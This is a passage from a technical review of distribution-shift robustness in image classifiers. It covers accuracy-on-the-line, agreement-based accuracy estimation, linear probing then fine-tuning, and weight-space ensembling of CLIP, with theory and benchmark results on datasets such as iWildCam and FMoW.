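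Training settings also matter on iWildCam. Fine-tuned models trained with weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, tend to lie above the line of those trained without it. But the models with the best ID and OOD scores used no weight decay. An ecologist should prefer those models, even though their effective robustness (the distance above the line) is lower.

Pretraining on much more data does not always move a model off the line either. A linear probe on CLIP's features lies above the line on CIFAR-10 but stays near it on FMoW. Miller and colleagues point out that CLIP's web images probably include far more pictures relevant to CIFAR-10, with classes such as dogs and trucks, than to classifying land use in satellite images. This fits with the weak zero-shot results on such images.

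Miller and colleagues also used CIFAR-10 to test how much of an OOD drop comes from training on the ID data. They took ImageNet classifiers that had not been trained on CIFAR-10 and restricted their answers to matching classes. They then compared the classifiers' accuracy on the original test set and on CIFAR-10.2, a later re-creation of it. Accuracy dropped less than it did for models trained on CIFAR-10, but it still dropped. So some of the usual drop seems to come from fitting the ID data and some from the new test set being harder.

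### A Gaussian model of the line

Why should there be a line at all? Miller and colleagues offer a simple model in which they can prove one. There are two equally common classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, and each "image" is a list of $d$ numbers drawn from a normal distribution around $y\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Under the shift, the mean and the standard deviation become

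$$\mu'=\alpha\mu+\beta\Delta,\qquad \sigma'=\gamma\sigma$$

where $\Delta$ is a random direction of length 1. The number $\alpha$ changes the strength of the signal, $\gamma$ changes the noise, and $\beta$ sets how far the classes move in the random direction.

A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$. Its accuracy on the original data satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})=\frac{\theta\cdot\mu}{\|\theta\|\sigma}$$

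and substituting the shifted mean and standard deviation gives

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})=\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})+\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The first term is a straight line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second term is the deviation from it, and it depends on the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and $\Delta$. In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost certainly close to perpendicular to any fixed one, so this cosine is small. Theorem 1 makes that precise. If $\theta$ is independent of $\Delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

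$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}})-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}})\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

The paper's simulation uses $\alpha=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$. A classifier with 90% ID accuracy has a probit of 1.28. Multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.90, or an OOD accuracy of about 81.5%. With the other simulation settings ($d=100{,}000$, $\beta=0.5$, $\sigma\approx0.032$), the theorem bounds the deviation from this probit at 0.14 with 95% probability, so the OOD accuracy should be between about 78% and 85%. With a hundred times as many dimensions, the bound shrinks to a tenth and the range narrows to roughly 81% to 82%.

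The independence assumption holds for any classifier trained only on the original data, because nothing in that data depends on $\Delta$. Pretraining can break the assumption if the pretraining data contains examples that resemble the shifted data. Those examples carry information about $\Delta$, and the classifier may tilt in that direction. With the settings above, a tilt as small as a cosine of 0.02 adds 0.32 to the OOD probit, which raises the OOD accuracy of the classifier with 90% ID accuracy from 81.5% to about 89%.

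Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 training examples from a distribution close to the shifted one, which raised out-of-distribution accuracy and lowered in-distribution accuracy. By this reasoning, ImageNet would contain useful information about how camera positions differ, but little about how satellite images changed after 2013.

Under the model, the relationship is also linear only if the shift preserves the shape of the data's variation, and tests on CIFAR-10 supported this. Adding equally strong noise in every direction to the images changes that shape, and R² was only 0.44. When the noise had the same covariance as the images, R² was 0.93. But the model can't be used to predict which real shifts will produce a linear relationship, because nobody knows how to measure these quantities for a new set of cameras.

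### When a better ID score goes with a worse OOD score

Assuming a random $\Delta$ is also generous because real shifts can work directly against something the model has learned. Suppose one species mostly appears on grass and another on sand in the training photographs, but the reverse is true at the new cameras. The more a model relies on the ground to tell them apart, the better its ID score and the worse its OOD score.

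Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, prove that ID and OOD performance can be inversely correlated in a simple linear regression, and they find the same pattern in real data. For Camelyon17, they took ten networks that the developers of WILDS had trained with different seeds. They froze all but the last layer of each network, retrained that layer with ten seeds, and tested it after each of ten passes through the training data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within nearly every network, more retraining raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy.

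They also trained 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushes classifiers trained together to rely on different features. These covered a wider range of scores and made it easier to see that OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point and then fell.

Teney and colleagues attribute earlier studies' failure to report this to their choice of models. When they kept only the classifiers with ten passes of retraining and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. The networks differ so much in OOD accuracy that the result looks like a vertical line. A study that keeps only models with near-top ID accuracy has the same problem, since it discards the models that could have shown a trade-off. The early-stopping results on Camelyon17 also suggest that the choice of which version of a model to plot matters a good deal.

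One weakness of the Camelyon17 evidence is that the ordinary classifiers differ very little in ID accuracy. The clearest patterns come from classifiers trained with the penalty, which few people would use in practice. But Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets using common training methods without the penalty, and found inverse correlations to some degree in four. One of the four was Waterbirds, which deliberately pairs birds with misleading backgrounds. They say it is difficult to estimate how often such correlations occur.

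Teney and colleagues also object to the advice that developers can concentrate on a single metric. I think the disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Miller and colleagues offer that advice only for shifts where the linear trend holds, and they explicitly reject the idea that people should work only on improving ID accuracy. The two groups still differ on what to assume about a new shift that nobody has checked, and Teney and colleagues seem right that a positive correlation is not a safe default.

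### Looking for a line without new labels

Checking whether ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line normally requires labelled OOD images, and people usually rely on ID accuracy because they lack these. Baek and colleagues partly solved this problem by measuring agreement, the share of images on which two models give the same answer, right or wrong, which requires no labels. When ID and OOD accuracy lie on a line, the ID and OOD agreement of pairs of neural networks also lie on a line, with nearly the same slope and intercept. Agreement shows no clear line when accuracy doesn't.

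| Task | Slope, accuracy | Slope, agreement | R², accuracy | R², agreement | Average prediction error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 0.952 | 0.954 | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.30 |
| iWildCam | 0.700 | 0.411 | 0.738 | 0.424 | 4.95 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.373 | 0.381 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 5.47 |

A user can predict a model's OOD accuracy by fitting the line to the agreements and applying it to the model's ID accuracy. On FMoW the agreement line has an intercept of −0.121, so it predicts about 55% OOD accuracy for a network with 60% ID accuracy, while the accuracy line predicts 53%. The errors in the table come from a refined version that also uses how often each model agrees with the others on the OOD images.

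Methods that estimate accuracy from a model's own confidence are sometimes just as good as the agreement method. One of them missed by 1.53 points on FMoW, and averaging the confidence gave an error of 4.46 points on iWildCam, slightly better than the agreement method. The main advantage of agreement is that users know not to trust the prediction if the agreements do not form a line. No good theory yet explains why the two lines coincide.

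This method is harder to use with pretrained models because fine-tuned copies of one model start from the same weights and usually train only briefly, so they tend to make the same mistakes on new data. Their OOD agreement is then too high, and the method underestimates the drop in accuracy. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) compared ways of making the copies differ. Shuffling the training data or giving each copy a different subset did not help enough, but starting each copy's final classification layer from different random weights did, both for linear probes on CLIP and for fully fine-tuned models.

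For linear probes on CLIP, the simpler version of the method had an average error of 7.3% on FMoW, compared with 8.8% for the best confidence-based method. These errors are percentages of the true accuracy, so at 40% accuracy, 7.3% is about 3 percentage points. Saxena and colleagues left iWildCam and Camelyon17 out of this comparison because the agreement lines were too weak. They also found that the method does not reliably compare different pretrained models zero-shot.

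### Newer tests

More recent results are mixed. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests image classifiers under disturbances of gradually increasing strength, again found that ID and OOD accuracy are correlated. Larger models lost less accuracy, but their higher ID accuracy explained this. In one family of vision transformers, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36 after accounting for ID accuracy, so extra parameters did not improve robustness beyond what ID accuracy predicted.

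Results on blood cells look more like those on Camelyon17. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) trained linear probes on 15 frozen image encoders, including general models such as CLIP and models specialized for blood or tissue. They used one collection of white blood cell images for training and three others, taken with different equipment, for the OOD tests. ID macro F1 was between 0.980 and 0.997 for every encoder. On the collection with the largest shift, it ranged from 0.386 to 0.704. DinoBloom-L, a blood-cell model, had the best ID score but ranked tenth on that collection, even though the collection was in its pretraining data.

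The rank correlation between ID and OOD scores in that test was 0.27. With only 15 encoders, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from weakly negative to fairly strongly positive. Near-perfect ID scores are also hard to rank. The ID test set has about 3,100 images, so if macro F1 is close to accuracy here, the best and worst encoders differ by only about 50 errors, and most of the others are much closer together.

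But the result holds for more than one pair of collections. Sharma and Tapadiva used each of the four collections in turn for training and tested on the other three. The median rank correlation over the 12 combinations was 0.45, and in eight of them the encoder with the best ID score was not the best on the new collection. Classifying each cell by its most similar training image, without a linear probe, raised the median to 0.65. They still recommend using labelled images from more than one source to choose an encoder.

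## Training the classifier first, then the whole model

Fine-tuning all of a pretrained model usually gives better ID accuracy than a linear probe, which trains only a classifier on the model's features, so researchers who studied robustness mostly used full fine-tuning. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed that full fine-tuning can do worse than the probe on OOD data. They also tested a compromise, LP-FT, which trains a linear probe first and then fine-tunes the whole network, starting from the probe's classifier instead of a random one. Some practitioners already did this, but not to improve robustness.

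### Results on ten shifts

Kumar and colleagues used six training sets and ten OOD test sets. Four of the test sets are variants of ImageNet, and two contain small photographs with the same classes as CIFAR-10. In DomainNet, the model trains on sketches and is tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In Living-17 and Entity-30, the training and test images share the same classes but show different subtypes. For example, the "bear" class of Living-17 has black bears and sloth bears in training, and brown bears and polar bears in the test. For FMoW, they trained on about 20,000 images from North America and tested on images from Africa and Europe.

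The experiments on ImageNet and DomainNet started from CLIP. Those on CIFAR-10, Living-17 and Entity-30 started from a network pretrained on ImageNet photographs without labels, using MoCo-v2. Those on FMoW started from a network pretrained on FMoW's own satellite images, also without labels. All training settings were chosen by in-distribution validation accuracy.

| Accuracy (%) | Full fine-tuning | Linear probe | LP-FT |
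|---|---|---|---|
| ID, average of six | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| OOD, average of ten | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| FMoW, ID | 56.5 | 49.1 | 51.8 |
| FMoW, OOD | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |

The averages favour LP-FT on both kinds of data, but its FMoW results are weaker. LP-FT is 4.7 points behind full fine-tuning on North American images. On the other continents it is level with the plain probe, given its 90% confidence interval of ±1.3 points. These scores are not comparable with worst-region accuracies on the WILDS version of FMoW, which splits the images by year.

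The probe's 6.9-point average lead over full fine-tuning on OOD data comes almost entirely from three test sets: DomainNet (24 points), ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of objects (18), and ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ordinary classifiers misclassify (18). On the other seven, the probe leads by an average of only 1.2 points. Full fine-tuning does better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, which re-create the original test sets and so involve only a small shift.

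LP-FT can outperform full fine-tuning under distribution shift even when both have the same ID accuracy. Kumar and colleagues compared two versions of the CIFAR-10 model that both had 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL, a set of photographs from a different source, the LP-FT version scored 90.2% and the fully fine-tuned one 81.8%. LP-FT therefore had higher effective robustness in this comparison.

### Feature distortion in a two-layer linear model

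Why would training more of the network make it worse on new data? Kumar and colleagues answer with a model simple enough to analyse exactly. It predicts a number from an input $x$ of $d$ numbers:

$$f(x)=v^\top Bx$$

The $k\times d$ matrix $B$ represents the pretrained network and turns the input $x$ into $k$ features. The vector $v$ is the final linear layer, or head. The correct answer is $v_\star^\top B_\star x$, and pretraining has supplied a matrix $B_0$ close to $B_\star$. The training inputs are the rows of a matrix $X$, and their correct answers form a vector $Y$. The training inputs span a space $S$ that covers only some of the $d$ directions, while OOD inputs also vary in the rest.

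Training lowers the squared error $\|XB^\top v-Y\|^2$. With $r=XB^\top v-Y$ for the vector of errors, the gradients are

$$\nabla_v=2BX^\top r,\qquad \nabla_B=2v\,r^\top X$$

A random head makes large errors, so $r$ is large and training changes both layers. But the gradient for $B$ has $X$ as its last factor. If a direction $u$ is perpendicular to every training input, then $Xu=0$, and training never changes the features $Bu$. Fine-tuning therefore changes the features of familiar inputs but not those of unfamiliar directions, which the paper calls feature distortion. The head adapts to the changed features and no longer fits the unchanged ones.

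A lower learning rate does not help. When the steps are very small, the difference $vv^\top-BB^\top$ stays constant throughout training, so the head cannot move far without the features moving too.

The main theorem turns this into a lower limit on the OOD error of full fine-tuning:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{OOD}}}\ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

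Here $L_{\text{OOD}}$ is the mean squared error on OOD data, and $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how strongly that data varies in its weakest direction. The cosine compares the directions the pretrained features respond to ($R_0$) with the directions missing from the training data ($S^\perp$). It is zero if some combination of features responds only to training directions. The vector $w_\star=B_\star^\top v_\star$ is the correct overall rule, and $\epsilon$ is the error in the pretrained features. The starting error of the head is $\varphi$, with

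$$\varphi^2=\left|(v_0^\top v_\star)^2-(v_\star^\top v_\star)^2\right|$$

where $v_0$ is the head before training.

The limit holds throughout training, so stopping early cannot avoid it. It is informative only when the features are good, because a large $\epsilon$ makes the right-hand side negative.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each input has two numbers and the model has one feature, with weights $(1,1)$. (The theorem assumes feature vectors of length 1, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) The correct head is 4, so the correct answer is 4 for both $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The training data contains only $(1,0)$.

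Full fine-tuning starts from an arbitrary head, say 1, and the model predicts 1 instead of 4. The gradient is −6 for both the head and the first feature weight. A step of size 0.01 raises both to 1.06 and leaves the second weight at 1. The head and first weight keep growing together until both equal 2, which makes their product 4.

| Training | Head | Feature weights | Prediction for (1,0) | Prediction for (0,1) |
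|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe | 4 | (1, 1) | 4 | 4 |
| Full fine-tuning from head 1 | 2 | (2, 1) | 4 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning from head 3.6 | 3.63 | (1.10, 1) | 4 | 3.63 |

Full fine-tuning fits the training data perfectly but predicts 2 for the new direction, half the correct value. In the last row, fine-tuning starts from a better head, 3.6, so only a small error is left to correct, the features hardly change, and the prediction for the new direction is 3.63. Starting from the probe's head of 4 leaves no error to correct, so fine-tuning changes nothing.

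Kumar and colleagues also prove that in the general linear model with perfect pretrained features, full fine-tuning from a random head always has some OOD error and LP-FT has none. The linear probe alone also has none in that case, so the proof does not show that fine-tuning after the probe helps. The argument for fine-tuning is that when the features are imperfect, a probe cannot fit even the ID data exactly, while full fine-tuning can. Kumar and colleagues could test whether LP-FT keeps OOD error low in that case, but could not prove that it does.

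For CLIP models, the text vectors of the class names are another good starting head. Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, started full fine-tuning from those vectors and used LP-FT as a baseline for their own method. In their results, LP-FT was at most about 3 points ahead of full fine-tuning, averaged over seven OOD test sets that include iWildCam and FMoW. In the original comparison, which used a random head and mostly different test sets, LP-FT led by 9.6 points. The theory would predict a smaller gap when full fine-tuning starts from a good head.

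### How well do real networks fit the theory?

The theory predicts that fine-tuning moves the features of ID images more than those of OOD images. On Living-17, the average distance moved was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. The OOD features moved less, as predicted, but only 11% less, whereas in the linear model features in unfamiliar directions do not move at all. In a deep network, all images pass through the same weights, so changing the features of one image generally changes those of others. The results matched the prediction about LP-FT much more closely. LP-FT moved the features about 20 times less than full fine-tuning on Living-17 and 30 times less on CIFAR-10.

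FMoW is the only one of the five datasets Kumar and colleagues measured where full fine-tuning moved the features of out-of-distribution images, here those from new continents (0.0562), more than those of in-distribution images, here those from North America (0.0487). *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models* reports a larger difference in the same direction for models of molecules and materials.

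In that 2026 paper, ordinary fine-tuning shifted the representations of ID test data by 3.75 and those of OOD data by 6.54. In cases like these, the problem seems to be that OOD features move in ways the training data does not control, not that they move too little.

Kumar and colleagues tested a second prediction, about early stopping. They chose the stopping point and learning rate for full fine-tuning based on OOD accuracy, which a real user could not do. Its average OOD accuracy rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for a probe tuned the same way. On FMoW, however, full fine-tuning did better, with 40.2% against the probe's 37.1%. Good settings for full fine-tuning existed there, but selecting by accuracy on ID validation images did not find them.

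### When the pretrained features do not suit the task

Little of the theory applies when the pretrained features are poor, and full fine-tuning can then be the better choice. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 test with an older pretrained network whose ImageNet accuracy was 10% worse. Full fine-tuning beat the probe on ID data (96% against 92%) and OOD data (71% against 66%).

This matters for satellite images because their FMoW network had already been pretrained on such images. They expected that full fine-tuning might do better with a network pretrained on ImageNet instead. The FMoW row in the table is therefore weak evidence about CLIP, which was pretrained on web images that include few satellite pictures.

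None of the ten shifts involves camera traps. That task probably requires changing the pretrained features, since the linear probe on CLIP's ViT-B/32 scored lower on new cameras than the fully fine-tuned WILDS network. This is weak evidence, because the networks differ in more than the training method.

In *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias*, Trivedi, Koutra and Thiagarajan (2023) measured how much a model's features need to change for different tasks. They used CKA, a similarity score that equals 1 when training leaves the features unchanged.

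| Training set | CKA after LP-FT | OOD, full fine-tuning (%) | OOD, linear probe (%) | OOD, LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Living-17 | 0.99 | 71.7 | 81.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet | 0.92 | 45.2 | 80.1 | 79.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.79 | 87.5 | 81.9 | 86.8 |

On the two tasks that need little change, LP-FT barely differs from the probe it starts from, and Trivedi and colleagues needed very low learning rates to keep it that close. On CIFAR-10, which needs the most change, full fine-tuning was slightly ahead. Full fine-tuning also beat the probe on STL, where Kumar and colleagues had found the opposite with the same type of pretrained network. Which method does better evidently depends on training details as well as on the features and the shift.

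LP-FT also did worse than full fine-tuning on some measures other than accuracy. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur and similar damage, it scored 69.2%, compared with 74.3% for full fine-tuning. Averaged over the three tasks, full fine-tuning ranked first for resisting deliberate pixel-level tampering and for giving realistic confidence on OOD data.

### Shortcuts in the training data

Besides distorting features, fine-tuning can go wrong because networks tend to rely on the simplest cue that works, even if a more complex one is more reliable. Trivedi and colleagues tested this by joining each CIFAR-10 photograph, which determined the label, to a handwritten digit that matched the photograph's class in at least 95% of training images. They then tested on STL photographs with randomly chosen digits, so the digit was useless.

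| Digit matches class in training | Full fine-tuning (%) | Linear probe (%) | LP-FT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60.2 | 79.1 | 84.2 |
| 99% | 36.3 | 78.6 | 78.1 |
| 100% | 27.0 | 77.0 | 75.5 |

The fully fine-tuned model learned to use the digit as a shortcut. LP-FT was the best method at 95% but did slightly worse than the probe when the digit was almost perfectly reliable, so the model had begun to learn the shortcut in LP-FT's second stage.

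One way to discourage shortcuts is to train the probe on features with small perturbations chosen to change its predictions as much as possible. On CIFAR-10, this raised the OOD accuracy of LP-FT from 86.8% to 89.0%, but it made almost no difference on the other two tasks. The features moved about as much as they did without the perturbations, so less distortion cannot explain the gain.

### How long to train the head

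Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, found a second reason why LP-FT changes features so little: the probe's head has much larger weights. They used the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's training by treating its outputs as linear in small changes to the weights. For a head with weight matrix $V$ and learning rate $\eta$, the changes in the features $\phi$ and the outputs $f$ are

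$$\Delta\phi(x)=\eta\sum_i\Theta(x,x_i)V^\top\delta_i,\qquad \Delta f(x)=\eta\sum_i\left[P(x,x_i)+V\,\Theta(x,x_i)V^\top\right]\delta_i$$

The error $\delta_i$ is the difference between the true label of example $i$ and the predicted probabilities. $\Theta$ describes how training on $x_i$ affects the features of $x$, and $P$ is the part of the change that comes from training the head alone. Probing makes $\delta_i$ smaller, as the original theory predicts. But the head $V$ appears once in the change to the features and twice in the change to the outputs, so the features change less for the same correction when the head is larger.

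In experiments with a language model, probing raised the size of the head from 0.78 to 31 on one dataset, while full fine-tuning left it at 0.78. Artificially enlarging the head also reduced feature change. But a large head makes the model overconfident. On the same dataset, the worst gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant fitted on validation data cut the gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for full fine-tuning. The analysis covers a single pass through the data, and the experiments use only text.

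A well-trained head can also protect the features too much. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) treats the length of the first stage as a setting to tune. When the head reaches 100% training accuracy, almost no error remains to drive changes in the features, so the paper recommends training the head for less time in that case. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that stopping at roughly 85% accuracy often works better than training the head to the end. This advice seems most relevant to tasks like camera traps, but choosing the stopping point by ID accuracy has the same weakness as any other choice based on ID accuracy.

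### A feature that pretraining missed

*Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a case where probing cannot succeed because pretraining has found all but one of the features that the correct answer depends on. In the experiment, 20 features were known and one was missing, and the training set had 4,000 examples of 500 numbers each.

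The probe gives the known features the wrong weights to make up for the missing feature. Once fine-tuning starts to learn the missing feature, those weights have to change, and the known features change with them. LP-FT only delayed this problem. It did well at first, but its test error then rose, and it ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning.

Two other methods worked better: training the head much faster than the rest of the network, and penalizing the distance of the inner weights from their pretrained values. Kumar and colleagues had tried versions of both on Living-17 and got 80.4% and 80.0% OOD accuracy, below LP-FT's 82.6%. The results may disagree because Living-17 consists of ImageNet pictures, which the network had already trained on, so it had little new to learn. Boursier and Flammarion also used artificial data and tested on the same distribution they trained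 on. They showed that LP-FT can fail to preserve features, but did not measure how this affects accuracy under a shift.

### Evidence from other settings

LP-FT has worked better in federated learning, where hospitals or other parties train a shared model without pooling their data. Each party can then fine-tune the model on its own data, but this can make it less accurate on the other parties' data. In *A Closer Look at Personalized Fine-Tuning in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Chen, Ghoukasian and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on the other parties' data kept falling as local training went on. Lowering the learning rate, updating only some of the weights and penalizing movement away from the shared model did not stop the decline. Across seven datasets, LP-FT gave the best balance between accuracy on a party's own data and accuracy on the others'.

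Another option is to combine the answers of a standard model and a more robust one. Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, adjusted each model's confidence to match its accuracy on ID validation data, then averaged the predicted probabilities. Over 11 shifts, the combination averaged 90.3% accuracy on ID data and 74.5% on OOD data, compared with 88.7% and 65.2% for the standard models and 86.8% and 72.3% for the robust ones. The gain on OOD data disappears when a misleading cue is linked to the opposite label in the new data. The method also requires running two networks on every image.

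## Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and the fine-tuned model

If two networks have the same architecture, a user can average their weights instead of their outputs and then run only one network. Wortsman and colleagues averaged the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning, and called the method WiSE-FT (weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning).

Averaging the weights was meant to avoid a trade-off between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift. Full fine-tuning of ViT-L/14@336px on ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 86.2%, but its average accuracy on five shifted test sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. The change varied by test set, with accuracy rising by 6 points on ImageNet-V2 and falling by 12 on ImageNet-A. Training settings could also change accuracy under shift with little effect on ImageNet accuracy. For the smaller ViT-B/16, two learning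 rates gave accuracies only 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but as much as 8 points apart under shift.

WiSE-FT starts from CLIP's image encoder, with the text vectors of the class names as the final classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning turns these weights, $\theta_0$, into new weights $\theta_1$. The last step averages the two sets, weight by weight:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta_1$$

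Setting $\alpha$ to 0 gives the zero-shot model, and setting it to 1 gives the fine-tuned one. At $\alpha=0.5$, a weight that is 0.20 in the zero-shot model and 0.30 in the fine-tuned model becomes 0.25. The averaged model at this setting scored 86.8% on ImageNet and 76.9% on the shifted sets, beating both original models on both kinds of data.

### Why averaging weights can work

Averaging the weights of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly. Suppose two networks each have two hidden units, and $\text{relu}(z)$ is $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The first computes $\text{relu}(x)-\text{relu}(-x)$, which equals $x$. The second has the same units in the opposite order, so it also computes $x$. But in the averaged network, each unit's input weight is $(1-1)/2=0$, so the output is always 0. Nothing makes networks trained from different random weights put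 the same feature in the same unit, and averaging two of them typically gives accuracy no better than guessing.

A fine-tuned model started from the zero-shot weights, so its units have probably kept roughly the same roles. Wortsman and colleagues found that on ImageNet and the five shifted sets, every $\alpha$ satisfied

$$\text{acc}(\theta_\alpha)\ \ge\ (1-\alpha)\,\text{acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\text{acc}(\theta_1)$$

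The right-hand side is the expected accuracy from choosing one of the two models at random for each image. At $\alpha=0.5$ it is 81.4% on ImageNet and 71.0% on the shifted sets, more than 5 points below the averaged model's accuracy. A straight path of low error therefore connects the two models, although nobody has fully explained the shape of that path.

The average is also more likely to beat both models if they make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues studied this by training only the final classifier, because averaging weights is then the same as averaging outputs. They found that the zero-shot and trained classifiers disagreed, with one of them right, more often than two classifiers trained on different halves of ImageNet did.

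The zero-shot model was also more confident than the trained classifier under shift, and less confident on ImageNet. Averaging their scores favours the more confident model. Suppose the trained classifier gives "lemon" a score of 5.0 and "orange" 4.5, while the zero-shot model gives them 3.0 and 5.0. The averages are 4.0 and 4.75, so the combined prediction is "orange".

### Averaging outputs instead

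When fine-tuning changes the whole network, averaging weights and averaging outputs generally give different results. They coincide if the outputs change linearly with the weights along the path:

$$f(\theta_\alpha)=f(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\nabla f(\theta_0)^\top(\theta_1-\theta_0)=(1-\alpha)f(\theta_0)+\alpha f(\theta_1)$$

This is a reasonable approximation if fine-tuning changes the weights only a little. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, derived an approximation for the difference in loss when the outputs are close to linear:

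$$L_{\text{weights}}-L_{\text{outputs}}\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{2}\left(-\frac{d^2L_{\text{weights}}}{d\alpha^2}+\beta^2\,\mathbb{E}_x\text{Var}_Y[\Delta f_Y(x)]\right)$$

Here $\Delta f_Y$ is the difference between the two models' scores for class $Y$, the variance is over classes drawn from the averaged model's predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ adjusts that model's confidence. The first term favours averaging weights if the loss along the path is bowl-shaped. The second term always favours averaging outputs, but it is small if the two models are similar or the averaged model is confident.

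Both kinds of averaging improved the trade-off on ImageNet. Averaging outputs takes twice the computation, but it also works with unrelated networks. When Wortsman and colleagues combined zero-shot CLIP with a separately trained EfficientNet-B6 in this way, average accuracy on the shifted sets rose from 62.3% for the EfficientNet alone to 75.9%, with almost no loss on ImageNet. Shared weights are therefore needed only to get the benefit with the computation of a single network.

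### Results on camera traps and satellite images

Wortsman and colleagues also fine-tuned ViT-L/14@336px on iWildCam and FMoW. The last column of the table uses the $\alpha$ that gave the best result, and a user would need labelled test images to identify it.

| Task and measure | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned | Average, α = 0.5 | Average, best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam, ID macro F1 | 15.1 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
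| iWildCam, OOD macro F1 | 15.5 | 39.9 | 46.1 | 46.4 |
| FMoW, ID accuracy | 28.0 | 73.3 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| FMoW, OOD worst-region accuracy | 23.8 | 46.0 | 49.5 | 49.7 |

At $\alpha=0.5$, averaging the weights added 6.2 points on new cameras and 3.5 points in the worst region on later satellite images, with almost no loss on ID data. The gap between old and new cameras narrowed from 12.2 to 9.7 points but remained large.

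### How can a weak zero-shot model help?

On most of the shifted versions of ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP was more accurate than the fine-tuned model, so it made sense to move the fine-tuned weights back towards the zero-shot ones. On images from new cameras, the zero-shot model's macro F1 is less than half the fine-tuned model's, but averaging the weights still helps.

Averaging might simply produce a better classifier for old and new cameras alike. On iWildCam, the ID score rose by 3.7 points. If OOD scores rose one for one with ID scores on the probit scale, the OOD score would have risen from 39.9 to about 43.5, which accounts for a little over half of the OOD gain. That assumption is generous, since Baek and colleagues fitted a slope of 0.700. A general improvement explains none of the OOD gain on FMoW at $\alpha=0.5$, where ID accuracy fell slightly.

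Complementary errors could also contribute. But zero-shot CLIP gets relatively few camera-trap images right, so to correct many of the fine-tuned model's mistakes, it would have to be confident only on the images it gets right.

I think a more plausible explanation is that the zero-shot score understates how useful the features from CLIP's encoder are, as the linear probes showed. Averaging moves the encoder back towards its pretrained features while keeping much of what the classifier learned from labelled images. Morelli and colleagues measured this shift on ImageNet. The features of a fine-tuned model had a CKA similarity of 0.40 to those of zero-shot CLIP, and averaging the weights raised it to 0.83. Averaging the two models' feature vectors directly gave 0.67.

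These measurements do not cover iWildCam or FMoW. A direct test on those datasets would average only the encoders and keep the fine-tuned classifier. If the gain remained, the zero-shot classifier's predictions could not be the cause.

### Smaller gains in later tests

Two later papers tested WiSE-FT on the same tasks with the smaller ViT-B/16 and found much less benefit. Goyal and colleagues tried ten values of $\alpha$ and chose the one with the best in-distribution validation score.

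| ViT-B/16 model | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | FMoW ID | FMoW OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goyal and colleagues, fine-tuned | 48.1 | 35.0 | 68.5 | 39.2 |
| Goyal and colleagues, averaged | 48.1 | 35.0 | no gain | no gain |
| Morelli and colleagues, α = 0.5 | 38.6 | 30.8 | 61.5 | 40.3 |
| Morelli and colleagues, best α | 44.8 | 33.1 | 69.2 | 42.1 |

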